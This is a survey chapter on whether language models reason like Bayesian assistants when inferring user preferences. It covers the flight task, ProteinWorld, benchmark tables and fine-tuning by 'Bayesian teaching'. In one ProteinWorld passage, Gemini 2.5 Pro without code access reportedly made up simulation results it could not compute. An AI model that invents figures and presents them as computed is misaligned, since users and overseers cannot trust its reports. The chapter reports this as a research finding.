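Gan, Tang and Liu (2026), in *Statistical Priors for Implicit Preferences*, argue that a language model shouldn't keep track of a user's habits. They study personal agents that choose among several tools for the same job, such as six apps that can all order a cappuccino. In their design, a language model identifies the kind of task the user wants done, and a small program on the user's device picks the tool that has served this user best. The language model overrides that pick only if the user names a tool.

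The program learns only whether the tool it picked was right, not which other tool would have been, so it has to try unfamiliar tools now and then. It chooses with a *bandit* algorithm, which adds a bonus to the estimated success rate of tools it has rarely tried. The algorithm keeps a numerical record of its estimates and their uncertainty, as Bayesian inference does, though it doesn't perform a full Bayesian update.

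Gan and colleagues simulated 50 users over 500 rounds, with 60 tools in ten categories. The table shows results with the language model Qwen3-30B for users who had one fixed favourite per category.

| How the agent chooses | Wrong picks in 500 rounds | Accuracy on new requests |
|---|---|---|
| Language model with a full record of past successes | 270 | 53% |
| Language model with the bandit's probabilities in its prompt | 344 | 34% |
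| Bandit alone | 140 | 80% |
| Bandit, with the language model handling named tools | 136 | 84% |

The second row is the most informative. The language model was given the bandit's probabilities and still chose badly, so a lack of information can't be the whole explanation. However, the simulation suits the bandit because preferences stay fixed and feedback is immediate and clear. Gan and colleagues list both as limitations, although they also tested noisy feedback and a sudden change in preferences.

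### A less certain benchmark

An approximate program can be a very good assistant but a poor standard. A language model that disagrees with the exact posterior in the flight task is wrong under the stated assumptions, but if the reference is approximate, the reference may be wrong instead. For example, a language model that found the user's favourite film half the time would beat the variational recommender's 41% but not the particle version's 56%, so if we had only the variational result, the model would seem to have outperformed Bayes' rule.

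Researchers can check an approximation on problems small enough to solve exactly, but the check has to use the same approximation. *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe* compared its programs with exact inference on two other tasks, guessing a word and working out hidden logic circuits. The programs and exact inference asked identical questions on the word task, and both always found the answer on the circuits task. But the programs kept an ordinary list of probabilities in those tasks, so the agreement doesn't test the bell curves used for films. The comparison with particles was the useful check for films. A designer can also double the number of particles and see whether the score changes, although a stable score doesn't prove that the particles cover every plausible user.

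These checks are harder to apply to a hybrid reference, because its hypotheses and likelihoods come from a language model. If that model and the one under test both predict that every traveller wants the cheapest flight, their predictions will match but be wrong for travellers who want something else.

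## How language models compare with the ideal

A computer can calculate the exact posterior for every user in the flight task, so researchers can check a language model against it in several ways. Accuracy is how often the model's recommendations match the user's choices, while *agreement* is the share of option sets on which the model recommends the same flight as the Bayesian Assistant. Researchers can also ask the model how probable it considers each preference and measure how far its answer is from the exact posterior.

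A common measure of that distance is the KL divergence introduced in the previous section, now with the exact posterior as the first argument and the model's as the second, measured in bits. It grows when the model gives too little probability to a user who is still possible, and becomes infinite if the model rules that user out. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) avoids infinite values by raising every probability to at least one in a million.

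The same model can score well on some of these measures and badly on others. In the small example, after the traveller picks A from (0.1, 0.9), (0.9, 0.2) and (0.4, 0.4), the exact posterior assigns probability 1/3 to each of (-1, 0), (-1, 1) and (0, 1). Suppose a model is certain that the traveller's weights are (-1, 1). Its average weights are then (-1, 1) and the exact ones are (-2/3, 2/3), which rank any set of flights in the same order. The model therefore has perfect agreement with the ideal and the same accuracy, but its KL divergence is infinite, or 11.7 bits with the one-in-a-million minimum. The mistake starts to matter once the traveller picks a flight that someone with weights (-1, 1) would never pick.

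A model's beliefs can also be close to the exact posterior and still lead to a different recommendation. If the model gives the three users probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, its distribution is only 0.014 bits from the exact posterior. But given flights at (0.1, 0.1) and (0.8, 0.9), the posterior-mean rule recommends the first flight under the model's beliefs and the second under the exact posterior.

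A model also scores higher on accuracy when its prior happens to match the users' preferences, as when Gemma reached about 60% on people with typical preferences. Using the model's stated probabilities instead avoids this problem, but its choices may not follow from them.

### The first results on the flight task

Qiu and colleagues tested eight models from 2024 and early 2025, none of them trained to reason at length before answering. The table shows accuracy in percent.

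| Assistant | After one round | After five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 37 | 37 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 37 | 40 |
| Llama 3 8B | 36 | 38 |
| Llama 3 70B | 45 | 58 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 37 | 37 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 42 | 49 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 40 | 42 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45 | 51 |
| Human participants | 39 | 47 |
| Bayesian Assistant | 58 | 81 |

Most of the models learned little after the first round. Llama 3 70B was the main exception, but it needed five rounds to reach the accuracy the Bayesian Assistant had after one. The smallest models stayed a few points above the 33% they would get by guessing.

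The human participants were 720 people recruited online, 15 for each of 48 simulated users. They improved more than most of the models, but the comparison is rough because their score comes from the option sets they saw during the five rounds, while the models' scores come from 100 new sets. The participants also made their fifth recommendation before learning the user's fifth choice, so they could base it on only four choices.

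People often used simple rules when they had little evidence. In two of the three rounds that Qiu and colleagues show for a user who ignores price, at least 60% of the participants picked the cheapest flight.

Further tests on Gemma 2 9B ruled out some simple explanations for its score of 37%. Its accuracy was still 37% after 30 rounds, so it wasn't merely learning slowly. It scored 36% when durations and prices were given as plain numbers between 0 and 1, so the problem wasn't reading them as text. Telling it to think step by step gave 39%, and a version without instruction training scored 36%.

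Gemma's accuracy also stayed about the same when the option sets were highly informative, although the Bayesian Assistant was almost perfect on them. In one example that Qiu and colleagues plot, Gemma kept giving high probability to reward functions that the user's choices had already contradicted.

### Stated beliefs and actual recommendations

Gemma's accuracy rose from 37% to 48% when Qiu and colleagues had it rate the user's preferences from 1 to 5 and then used the posterior-mean rule to pick the flight. The same method raised Llama 3 8B's accuracy from 38% to 47% and GPT-4.1 Mini's from 42% to 50%. These models had learned something about the user that they didn't use in their own recommendations.

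The models' own recommendations often differed from the ones computed from their stated beliefs. The two matched 46% of the time for Gemma and 32% of the time for Llama 3 8B, which is about as often as random picks would. For the human participants, they matched 42% of the time. Recommendations computed from the participants' stated beliefs were also slightly less accurate than the ones they made directly, at 45% against 47%, although the two figures come from different option sets.

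In the most informative test, Qiu and colleagues gave Gemma the correct probabilities by writing the Bayesian Assistant's posterior into the conversation as a list of percentages for each feature.

| What Gemma's prompt contained | Accuracy of its own recommendations | Accuracy computed from its stated beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| The user's choices | 37% | 48% |
| The choices and Gemma's own stated beliefs | 38% | 53% |
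| The choices and the exact posterior | 38% | 62% |

The percentages for each feature are enough to calculate the average weights, so a program given the same list would have reached 81% accuracy. Gemma's own recommendations barely improved with it. When Gemma only had to report the user's preferences, recommendations based on its answers were 62% accurate, so it didn't reliably repeat the information it had been given. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that a better way of presenting the posterior might have helped. Still, Gemma evidently had trouble both forming beliefs and acting on them.

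Gemma's accuracy also depends on how the researchers asked for its predictions. The 48% figure comes from the probabilities it assigned to the numbers 1 to 5 as the next word. When they had it write out a percentage for each rating instead, accuracy was 41%.

A model's internal activations may contain information that it doesn't report. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) studied three open models in games with hidden information, including a form of poker. They trained linear models, called probes, to predict the hidden facts from the activations. In four of five comparisons, the probes were more accurate than the models' stated answers.

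The games showed a similar gap between beliefs and actions. In about 95% of them, the best move given the probe's predictions would have earned more than the model's actual move. Writing those predictions into the prompt didn't consistently improve play, much as the exact posterior didn't help Gemma. A probe can only show that information is present in the activations, so these results don't show that the model had a belief and ignored it.

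### What changes when models can reason

Filbry and colleagues tested newer models and found that reasoning makes a large difference. In their main task, ProteinWorld, the model has to identify which of eight invented proteins a user has found. The prompt gives the model everything it needs to calculate the posterior: the prior, the distribution of eight attributes for each protein, and a description of what each of six experiments measures. The model can't rely on memory because the names and numbers are new in each of the five worlds. Each protein was the right answer once in each world, for a total of 40 runs.

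In the simple version, every experiment reveals one attribute exactly. The likelihood for a protein is the height of its bell curve at the observed value. In a smaller example with four proteins, an experiment gives a value of -1.47. The curve's height there is 0.354 for Xylocorein, 0.012 for Nebulase and almost zero for the other two. All four proteins are equally likely at first, so the exact posterior is 96.7% for Xylocorein and 3.3% for Nebulase. Gemma 4 31B, an open model from 2026, answered 64.3% and 35.7% without reasoning, which is 0.46 bits from the exact posterior. With reasoning, it got the probabilities right to three decimal places.

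The full test gave similar results. None of the five models tested without reasoning tracked the posterior accurately. By the end, they assigned the right protein a probability at least 30 percentage points lower than did an exact Bayesian program that selected its own experiments. Three of the models could also reason, and with reasoning their KL divergence stayed close to zero regardless of the number of experiments. Gemma 4 31B matched the exact program throughout. The remaining errors were mostly arithmetic mistakes or answers cut off when the model ran out of space.

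This accuracy took a lot of computation. After finding the right posterior, the models often kept checking it for thousands of tokens (the word fragments that models produce). An assistant that did this after every click would be slow.

In the hard version, the attributes affect each other and each experiment depends on several of them, so no formula gives the likelihood. The reference program estimates it from 30,000 random draws per protein. Filbry and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Pro on this version with and without the ability to run Python code. The table shows one example with two experiments. I calculated the KL divergences in the last row from the probabilities above them.

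| Protein | Reasoning only | Reasoning, told not to simulate | Reasoning and code | Reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronocortin | 10.2% | 54.6% | 37.2% | 36.0% |
| Glycorectin | 0.8% | 45.4% | 21.4% | 21.6% |
| Luminase | 4.3% | 0% | 14.8% | 16.2% |
| Somatoplexin | 84.7% | 0% | 26.6% | 26.1% |
| KL divergence | 1.5 bits | 7.1 bits | under 0.01 bits | |

With reasoning only, Gemini set up the problem correctly and concluded that it needed a simulation. It had no way to run one, so it made up the results. When prompted not to simulate, it plugged in average values and ruled out two proteins that together had a probability of 42%. With code, it wrote a correct simulation using a million draws. Across all 40 runs, code brought both the KL divergence and the gap to the exact program close to zero.

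In the animal version of 20 Questions, nobody can write down how likely each answer is for every animal, so Filbry and colleagues asked the model itself. For example, they asked how likely a yes to "Does it swim?" would be for a platypus. They multiplied these likelihoods together and compared the result with the model's overall judgement of which animals still fitted. With reasoning, Gemma 4 31B's judgements remained mostly consistent with its likelihoods for up to ten questions. Without reasoning, all the models' judgements soon diverged from what their own likelihoods implied.

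According to Filbry and colleagues, *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian* (Chen, Jörke and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar reference. It compares a model's posterior with the product of the model's own prior and likelihoods over four fixed hypotheses. A model can hold false beliefs about animals or users and still pass this kind of test, as long as those beliefs are consistent with one another.

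Reasoning also weakens the case for some of the hybrid designs in the previous section. Filbry and colleagues rebuilt BED-LLM, the program that manages hypotheses and questions for a language model, and tested it with three current open models. They then described the procedure in a prompt and let the same models reason through it. The models guessed animals as well with the prompt as with the program, and at some points better.

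An assistant still has a reason to store its beliefs outside the model. In separate conversations, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a Democrat a 50% chance of winning the 2028 US presidential election and a non-Democrat a 55% chance, which add up to 105%. Such contradictions appeared in more than half of the scenarios for almost every combination of model and test. When Filbry and colleagues asked the related questions in one conversation, Gemini contradicted itself in 10% of the scenarios and Gemma 4 31B in one out of 30.

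### Making predictions and gathering evidence

*BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) reports weaker results than Filbry and colleagues, but it covers only older Llama and Qwen models without reasoning. In the simplest task, the model is given the results of 100 flips of a coin with an unknown bias and predicts the next one. With a uniform prior, the exact probability of heads is (heads + 1) ÷ (flips + 2), so 25 heads in 100 flips give 25.5%. The smaller models' predictions were often too close to 50%, while the larger models' often went too far towards 0% or 100%.

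In another task, the model receives 50 film ratings from a user who belongs to one of four types, and must infer the type and predict the user's rating of another film. Samanta and colleagues measured the error as half the sum of the absolute differences between the model's probabilities and the exact ones, on a scale from 0 to 100. The Qwen model with 32 billion parameters had a lower error than the one with 3 billion for the user's type (47 versus 61), but a higher error for the predicted rating (66 versus 37). The Llama models showed the same pattern.

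This resembles Gemma's failure to use what it had inferred about flights, but part of the rating error comes from the task. The prompt gives only the average rating of each film by each type of user, while the exact program has the full distribution. Even a model that identifies the type perfectly can't tell whether an average of three stars means that everyone gives three or that half give one and half give five.

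Language models can also do worse when they get information through conversation. In a medical task, Samanta and colleagues either gave the models a patient's symptoms as plain notes or had them talk to a simulated patient who reported the symptoms accurately. Talking to the patient lowered the probability of the correct urgency level by 5 to 17 percentage points for five of the seven models. The two largest models showed no clear difference.

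An assistant that can ask questions has to gather evidence as well as draw conclusions from it. In *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*, Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026) separated these two skills with a game of four buttons. One button lights up red 90% of the time and the other three 50% of the time. The player presses one button per round for 2 to 15 rounds, with some buttons temporarily blocked, and then names the one they think is the 90% button. The best possible strategy succeeds in 67.8% of games. The 46 people who finished all 100 games succeeded in about 61%, roughly the same as the best models.

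To find out where the failures came from, Guiomar and colleagues kept each player's button presses but replaced the final answer with the most probable one given the evidence. Any shortfall from 67.8% that remains after this change must come from pressing the wrong buttons, and the rest of the player's loss comes from drawing the wrong conclusion.

| Player | Loss from gathering evidence | Loss from drawing conclusions |
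|---|---|---|
| People | 1.5 points | 5.8 points |
| Models with extended reasoning | 5.1 points | 2.9 points |

Extended reasoning cut the models' loss from conclusions by 10.9 points on average, but their loss from gathering evidence by only 3.0. People pressed the most probable button more consistently than the models did, which is the best strategy in this game. The flight task can't measure this weakness in gathering evidence, because the assistant doesn't choose which flights appear. ProteinWorld can't either, because a program selects the experiments by their expected information gain under the model's beliefs.

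### How much the model is told

Much of the difference between the flight task and ProteinWorld may come from the prompt. In ProteinWorld, the model receives the hypotheses, the prior and the likelihood, so it only has to calculate. In the flight task, the user says their preferences are specific and stay the same, and asks the assistant to figure them out. The model isn't told that each feature counts separately, that there are five possible weights, or that someone who loves long, expensive flights is as common as someone who hates them.

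The Bayesian Assistant has this information built in. A person or model that starts from the reasonable guess that most travellers want cheap flights would probably score below 81% even with flawless reasoning, because half of the simulated users who care about price want to pay more. A model's gap to the Bayesian Assistant therefore reflects both poor reasoning and missing information. Missing information can't fully explain Gemma's gap, because its recommendations hardly improved when it had the exact posterior.

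If the prompt listed the 624 reward functions and explained how users choose, a current model that can run code could probably match the Bayesian Assistant, because the program it would need is simpler than the simulation Gemini wrote for ProteinWorld. But Qiu and colleagues didn't test any reasoning models, and the newer studies discussed here don't repeat the flight task. These studies therefore don't show how well a reasoning model would do with the original prompt, where it has to decide which preferences a traveller might have.

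## Training language models to imitate the ideal

Instead of describing the possible preferences in a prompt, researchers can train a language model on examples of good recommendations. Qiu and colleagues did this with three models that had barely beaten chance in the flight task: Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. They call the method *Bayesian teaching*, and it has three steps:

1. Each of the 624 simulated users has ten five-round dialogues with the Bayesian Assistant. This gives 6,240 dialogues and 31,200 recommendations.
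2. A program writes the dialogues out as text, in the same format as the test.
3. The language model reads each dialogue and predicts the assistant's words. Training adjusts the model's parameters to make the Bayesian Assistant's recommendation more probable.

The method is ordinary fine-tuning, which continues a model's training on a small set of chosen texts. The training dialogues contain only the flights, the recommendations and the user's replies, not the 624 probabilities. One pass through the data took about an hour per model on four data-centre chips.

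For comparison, Qiu and colleagues tried *oracle teaching*, in which the assistant in the training dialogues has access to the user's weights and always recommends the flight the user wants. The table shows accuracy in percent on new option sets. Before training, all three models scored 37% or 38% after five rounds.

| Model | Oracle teaching, one round | Oracle teaching, five rounds | Bayesian teaching, one round | Bayesian teaching, five rounds |
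|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 50 | 61 | 57 | 76 |
| Llama 3 8B | 48 | 62 | 57 | 75 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 43 | 53 | 55 | 68 |

Both kinds of training helped a great deal, but Bayesian teaching helped more in every case. After one round, Gemma and Llama were within a point of the Bayesian Assistant's 58%. They fell further behind as evidence accumulated and the Bayesian Assistant rose to 81% after five rounds. Qiu and colleagues leave open whether larger models, or models trained to reason at length, would gain as much.

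### Why a wrong guess can be the better lesson

The oracle's recommendations are always right, while the Bayesian Assistant's are wrong about 40% of the time over the five rounds. But the oracle uses information the language model doesn't have.

In the small example, the choice of A left (-1, 0), (-1, 1) and (0, 1) equally likely. The next flights are (0.2, 0.3), (0.6, 0.8) and (0.9, 0.1). The oracle recommends the first flight if the traveller cares only about price, and the second otherwise. The flights and choices up to that point are the same in all three cases, so a model trained on the oracle's recommendations gets conflicting answers to the same problem. The Bayesian Assistant recommends the second flight in all three cases because it is the best guess the evidence allows.

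Qiu and colleagues hypothesised that such guesses would teach a model to stay uncertain and revise its beliefs. There is also a statistical reason to expect them to work better than the oracle's answers, which are noisy, though not misleading. If the situation above came up three times with random travellers, there would be a 26% chance that most of the oracle's answers favoured the first flight. With unlimited dialogues, a flexible enough model could learn from the oracle how often users with a given history pick each flight. It could then recommend the most likely one, which is at least as accurate on average as the Bayesian Assistant's rule. But exact repeats are extremely rare in the flight task, so the model has to average over dialogues that are only similar.

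Noise of this kind should matter less with more data. Qiu and colleagues saw no significant improvement when they trained on more dialogues, but they don't report the results separately for the two kinds of teaching.

Another drawback of oracle teaching is that the user in the training dialogues never corrects a recommendation, because the oracle is never wrong. In the test, the model is often wrong and has to learn from corrections.

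In a control experiment, Qiu and colleagues replaced 40% of the oracle's recommendations with a randomly chosen wrong flight, to test whether errors help by preventing the model from memorising its training data. Gemma's accuracy after five rounds fell from 61% to 45% and varied a lot between training runs. These dialogues contain plenty of corrections, so neither errors nor corrections are enough to explain the advantage of Bayesian teaching.

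Another control trained Gemma on Bayesian Assistants with the wrong prior. Gemma's accuracy was 71% when the assistant started from Gemma's own stated prior, and 66% when it started from the opposite. Both beat oracle teaching, so the advantage doesn't depend on giving the assistant the correct prior.

Even with these controls, it is unclear how much of the benefit comes from Bayes' rule and how much from consistency. A program that always recommended the flight most similar to the user's earlier choices would also give consistent answers, without calculating probabilities. Training on its recommendations would help separate the two explanations.

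### What the trained models know about the user

Bayesian teaching does not train models to describe users' preferences, but Gemma and Llama became better at it anyway. Qiu and colleagues computed recommendations from each model's ratings of the user's preferences. After this training, those recommendations were 72% accurate for both models, up from 48% for Gemma and 47% for Llama. The figure for Qwen was only 36%, although Qwen's own recommendations were 68% accurate, so it had evidently learned to recommend flights without learning to describe what the user wanted.

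A model can also infer a user's preferences better than it uses them. When Qiu and colleagues trained Gemma only to state the user's most probable reward function, recommendations computed from its ratings were 79% accurate, but the recommendations it made directly were only 55% accurate. Training on both tasks brought the two figures to 79% and 78%, close to the Bayesian Assistant's accuracy.

A model could also imitate the recommendations without forming anything like a posterior. Tsvilodub and colleagues used the following tests to check whether the trained versions of Gemma did this. All scores are for the fifth round.

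| Test | Bayesian teaching | Oracle teaching |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the Bayesian Assistant | 0.84 | 0.69 |
| KL divergence of decoded beliefs from the exact ones (lower is better) | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Correct response to edited beliefs (0.5 means no response) | 0.77 | 0.52 |
| Agreement when a program decides from the decoded beliefs | 0.86 | 0.78 |

The first row measures only behaviour. The models' mistakes are also informative, because a model that weighs the flights as the Bayesian Assistant does should usually pick the Assistant's second choice when it misses the first. When Gemma with Bayesian teaching disagreed with the Assistant, it gave the Assistant's second choice an average probability of 52% and the Assistant's last choice 17%. With oracle teaching, the figures were 48% and 26%.

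For the second row, Tsvilodub and colleagues trained linear probes on Gemma's internal activations to predict the Bayesian Assistant's probabilities after four rounds, just before the final recommendation. The probes recovered very little from the first 15 or so of Gemma's 42 layers, but the probabilities became readable between layers 15 and 25. Assigning equal probability to all five possible weights would score between 0.62 and 0.77, depending on the feature, and Gemma without extra training scored about as badly.

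A probe can find information that the model never uses, so the third test changes the beliefs. It works as follows:

1. Choose a preference, such as a liking for long flights. Average Gemma's activations over the 500 training examples in which the Bayesian Assistant was most convinced of that preference.
2. In a new dialogue, mix this average half and half with Gemma's own activations. Do this in eight neighbouring layers, for the user's fourth reply and the 32 tokens after it.
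3. Give the Bayesian Assistant the same preference and see whether its recommendation changes.
4. Check whether Gemma switches to the same flight when the program switches, and keeps its recommendation when the program doesn't. The score is the average of these two success rates.

Gemma with Bayesian teaching scored 0.77, and a random edit of the same size barely affected its recommendations. Gemma with oracle teaching scored 0.52, or 0.54 according to an appendix, so the edits had almost no useful effect. But Tsvilodub and colleagues had chosen the layers and tokens that worked best for Gemma with Bayesian teaching, and different ones might have worked better for the version with oracle teaching.

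In the last test, Tsvilodub and colleagues separated beliefs from decisions by applying the posterior-mean rule to the decoded beliefs to choose the flight. With Bayesian teaching, this raised agreement only from 0.84 to 0.86, so Gemma was already making nearly the best use of the beliefs the probes could find. With oracle teaching, agreement rose from 0.69 to 0.78, so Gemma contained useful information that it didn't use.

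Tsvilodub and colleagues conclude that Bayesian teaching makes Gemma "as Bayesian as its beliefs allow", but they don't call it a genuine Bayesian decision maker. Its beliefs are only approximately right, and editing them doesn't always have the expected effect. When the edit changed the program's beliefs only slightly, Gemma changed its recommendation in 66% of the cases where it should have, compared with 88% for the largest changes. The edits also replace a finished belief, so they can't show how Gemma forms that belief or combines it with the available flights.

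Bayes' rule gives the same posterior whether a program updates after every choice or processes all the choices together at the end. In an exploratory test of which method Gemma uses, Tsvilodub and colleagues blocked parts of its attention, the mechanism that lets a model draw on earlier text, so that it could use only one of the two. Agreement fell from 0.84 to 0.56 when Gemma had to carry a running belief from round to round, and to 0.68 when it could only process all the choices together at the end. Gemma therefore seems to rely more on processing the whole history at once, though neither method fully accounts for its performance.

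The evidence is weaker for the other models. Editing beliefs had less effect on Llama and almost none on Qwen, which fits Qwen's inability to state what it had learned. Tsvilodub and colleagues also write that ordinary training on correct answers "cannot" produce the same use of beliefs. Their experiments support only the narrower claim that it didn't with these 6,240 dialogues.

### A teacher that also asks questions

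In the flight task, the assistant never has to decide what to ask. *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe*, by Baichuan Li, Yanling Chang and Alfredo Garcia, extends the training to assistants that do. The teacher is the variational program described earlier, which asks the question with the highest expected information gain. The student is Llama 3.1 8B, which the researchers fine-tuned separately for three tasks:

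- *Films*: ask a user to compare ten pairs of films, then recommend one of 40 others.
- *Circuits*: work out three hidden logic circuits by asking for 18 of their 24 outputs.
- *Words*: find a secret word among 40, using feedback on the letters of each guess.

The experiment compared two kinds of training text. One contained only the teacher's questions and final decisions. The other also included the teacher's beliefs, which the student had to write down before acting on them. For films, the student wrote an estimate of the user's eight weights before each question. Before the recommendation, it also wrote a score for each of the 40 films, so it only had to pick the film with the highest score.

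| Measure | Before training | Actions only | Written beliefs | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Films: rank of the recommendation (0 is best) | 0.496 | 0.396 | 0.100 | 0.071 |
| Films: recommended the user's favourite | 3% | 9% | 35% | 41% |
| Circuits: all three correct | 0% | 92% | 93% | 100% |
| Words: average number of guesses | 32.0 | 19.2 | 3.4 | 2.3 |

A rank of 0.496 is about what random recommendations would get, while 0.100 corresponds to recommending roughly the fourth or fifth best film out of 40. Most of that improvement comes from writing out the beliefs.

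To find out why actions alone were not enough, Li and colleagues tested the student's questions and recommendations separately. When the student received the teacher's questions and the user's answers, it still recommended the favourite film only 9% of the time. A near-exact Bayesian program working from the student's own dialogue recommended it 31% of the time. The student had asked reasonably useful questions but couldn't turn the answers into a recommendation. This problem hardly arises with circuits, because the answers already contain 18 of the 24 outputs the student has to report.

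A better teacher didn't always produce a better student. For films, a teacher with a more accurate particle posterior raised the student's success rate from 35% to 41%. For circuits, the exact Bayesian teacher and the variational teacher both solved every case, but when students were trained on actions alone, the exact teacher's student solved 64% and the variational teacher's solved 92%. Training on written beliefs as well narrowed the gap to 84% and 93%. Li and colleagues suspect that the exact teacher was harder to imitate because it chose randomly between equally good questions, but they haven't shown this.

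How the teacher chose its questions mattered more consistently. Replacing random questions with the most informative ones raised the student's success rate by 17 percentage points for films and 42 for circuits. Llama 3.1 70B, a larger language model, was a poor substitute for the Bayesian teacher. Its students recommended the favourite film 5% of the time and solved no circuits.

Li and colleagues trained only one student for each condition, so small differences may be due to chance. In the word task, two action-only students trained on identical dialogues differed by 3.8 guesses on average. The gap between the two circuit students is large, but it would be more convincing if it appeared in several training runs.

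All these teachers need a list of hypotheses and a likelihood. *Reducing Belief Deviation in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM Agents* (Zou, Chen and colleagues, 2025) avoids this requirement by rewarding the model for successful outcomes and cutting training dialogues short when the model stops making progress.

### How far the training carries over

There is little reason to train a language model to recommend flights to these simulated users, because the Bayesian Assistant is more accurate and needs much less compute. The training is more useful if it carries over to tasks for which nobody can write such a program. Qiu and colleagues tested their flight-trained models on hotels and on shopping for real products, without further training. The table gives percentage accuracy after five rounds.

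| Task and model | Before training | Oracle teaching | Bayesian teaching | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotels, Gemma | 37 | 53 | 66 | 81 |
| Hotels, Llama | 41 | 56 | 65 | 81 |
| Hotels, Qwen | 36 | 48 | 59 | 81 |
| Shopping, Gemma | 54 | 61 | 73 | 84 |
| Shopping, Llama | 59 | 63 | 70 | 82 |
| Shopping, Qwen | 43 | 66 | 69 | 81 |

The ceiling for hotels is the Bayesian Assistant. For shopping, it is the same language model trained directly on shopping dialogues.

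The models trained with Bayesian teaching were about 10 percentage points less accurate on hotels than on flights, even though hotels are an easy test of transfer. Like flights, hotels have four features, and the simulated users again have a weight for each one.

The shopping result is more impressive because ordinary product descriptions replace the four fixed features. Bayesian teaching on flights closed about half to two thirds of the gap to the ceiling. Gemma trained directly on shopping reached 76% after one round, more than the flight-trained version reached after five. The remaining gap is therefore probably due in part to missing knowledge of the products and of what these shoppers tend to want.

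Some of the transfer doesn't depend on Bayesian targets. For Qwen, oracle teaching accounts for 23 of the 26 points gained on shopping, and the remaining difference isn't statistically significant. Practice at using a user's earlier choices may be enough to produce much of the gain. For Gemma and Llama, however, Bayesian teaching was significantly better than oracle teaching.

Li and colleagues found almost no transfer between tasks. They trained students on two of their three tasks and tested them on the third, keeping the answer format the same to rule out formatting as the obstacle. The students recommended the favourite film 2.8% of the time, compared with 2.2% for the untrained model, and needed 30.0 guesses to find the word instead of 30.6. They solved no circuits, and the answers to their questions were enough to identify the circuit in 5% of cases, down from 46% before training. Explicitly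 teaching the students to rank questions by information gain on two tasks didn't help on the third either.

The two results are compatible because the task changes much more between training and testing in one test than in the other. In flights, hotels and shopping, the assistant sees some options, recommends one and learns which one the user wanted, so a model that has learned to look for what the chosen options have in common can use the same procedure in all three. Films, circuits and words share only the abstract problem of reducing uncertainty by asking questions. A good question about a circuit is very different from a good guess at a word, and the final decisions require different calculations.

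Qiu and colleagues' results therefore support training a model on simple simulated choices to prepare it for more realistic ones, at least when the interaction stays the same, but they don't show that the model has learned Bayesian reasoning in general. The film task would be a useful intermediate test for the flight-trained models because it also involves weighted features and choices between options. If a program picked the questions, any failure would have to come from how the model drew conclusions about the user or acted on them.

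## When the user does not fit the model

Real travellers make mistakes, and they may want something that none of the 624 reward functions in the flight task describes. The model is *misspecified* when no hypothesis on the assistant's list, combined with the likelihood, describes how the user really chooses. Bayes' rule still produces probabilities then, but the assistant can become certain of something false, and seeing more of the user's choices may not correct it.

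### One careless click

Suppose the traveller in the small example cares only about a low price, so the true weights are (-1, 0). The flights are A (0.1, 0.9), B (0.9, 0.2) and C (0.4, 0.4). The traveller likes A best but clicks C by accident. Under the hard-choice likelihood, only a (-1, -1) user would pick C, so the assistant becomes certain that the traveller wants cheap, short flights.

In the next round, the traveller chooses carefully and takes (0.2, 0.9) over (0.3, 0.1) and (0.8, 0.5). A (-1, -1) user would have taken (0.3, 0.1), so no hypothesis is left.

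The table shows the results for two likelihoods that allow mistakes. One is the softmax likelihood with β = 5. The other assumes a fixed error rate, with the user picking the best flight 90% of the time and each of the other two 5% of the time, however bad they are.

| User | Softmax, after C | Softmax, after both choices | 10% error rate, after both choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| (-1, 0), the true user | 13% | 44% | 24% |
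| (0, 1) | 5% | 26% | 24% |
| (1, 1) | 9% | 13% | 1% |
| (-1, -1) | 45% | 7% | 24% |
| (-1, 1) | 1% | 7% | 24% |
| (0, -1) | 19% | 2% | 1% |
| (1, 0) | 5% | 1% | 1% |
| (1, -1) | 2% | under 0.1% | 1% |

With softmax, the true user is the most probable after both choices. This user lost only 0.3 in reward by picking C instead of A, while a (-1, -1) user would have lost 0.7 in the second round. The fixed error rate assigns these mistakes the same probability, so it can't distinguish between the four users who would have made exactly one mistake.

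Which likelihood is better depends on why people make mistakes. In *Residual Reward Models* (2025), a study of robots that learn from people's comparisons, softmax users make most of their mistakes on close comparisons, while users with a fixed error rate get easy and hard ones wrong equally often, which produces answers that no reward function can explain. *Preference Elicitation for Step-Wise Explanations in Logic Puzzles* (2025) combines the two in its simulated users, who choose by a softmax-type rule but also have a 10% chance of giving the wrong answer. The paper justifies this on the grounds that real people make errors even when the options are far apart.

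Mistakes can also depend on the options. A traveller who keeps misreading overnight arrival times will avoid certain flights as consistently as someone who dislikes them. *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested a leading method for filtering out wrong answers and found that such errors can be harder to detect than uniform ones, because they correlate with the options' features.

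### Real people as users

Qiu and colleagues also had the 500 people who rated their own flight preferences act as the users in the flight task. Each picked a favourite from three flights in each of five rounds. They had to think for at least 30 seconds before selecting a flight and were instructed to stay consistent with their ratings. They still picked the flight their ratings implied only 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random picks. About 40% of participants matched their ratings in at least four rounds.

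All the assistants were considerably less accurate with these people than with simulated users. The language models trained with Bayesian teaching were more accurate than the Bayesian Assistant itself.

Carelessness may not explain the 60% figure. A rating from 1 to 5 is coarse and can't express a fixed budget or a liking for midday flights. People may also misjudge what they want. If a participant's choices contradict their ratings, another of the 624 reward functions might still fit those choices perfectly.

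If the mismatches were all random mistakes, even a perfect assistant could learn very little. Suppose a user picks the best of three flights 60% of the time and each of the other two 20%. One choice then gives at most log₂ 3 − 1.37 = 0.21 bits about which flight the user likes best, compared with 1.585 bits from a user who never errs. Five choices would give at most about one bit.

### Is the language model more robust?

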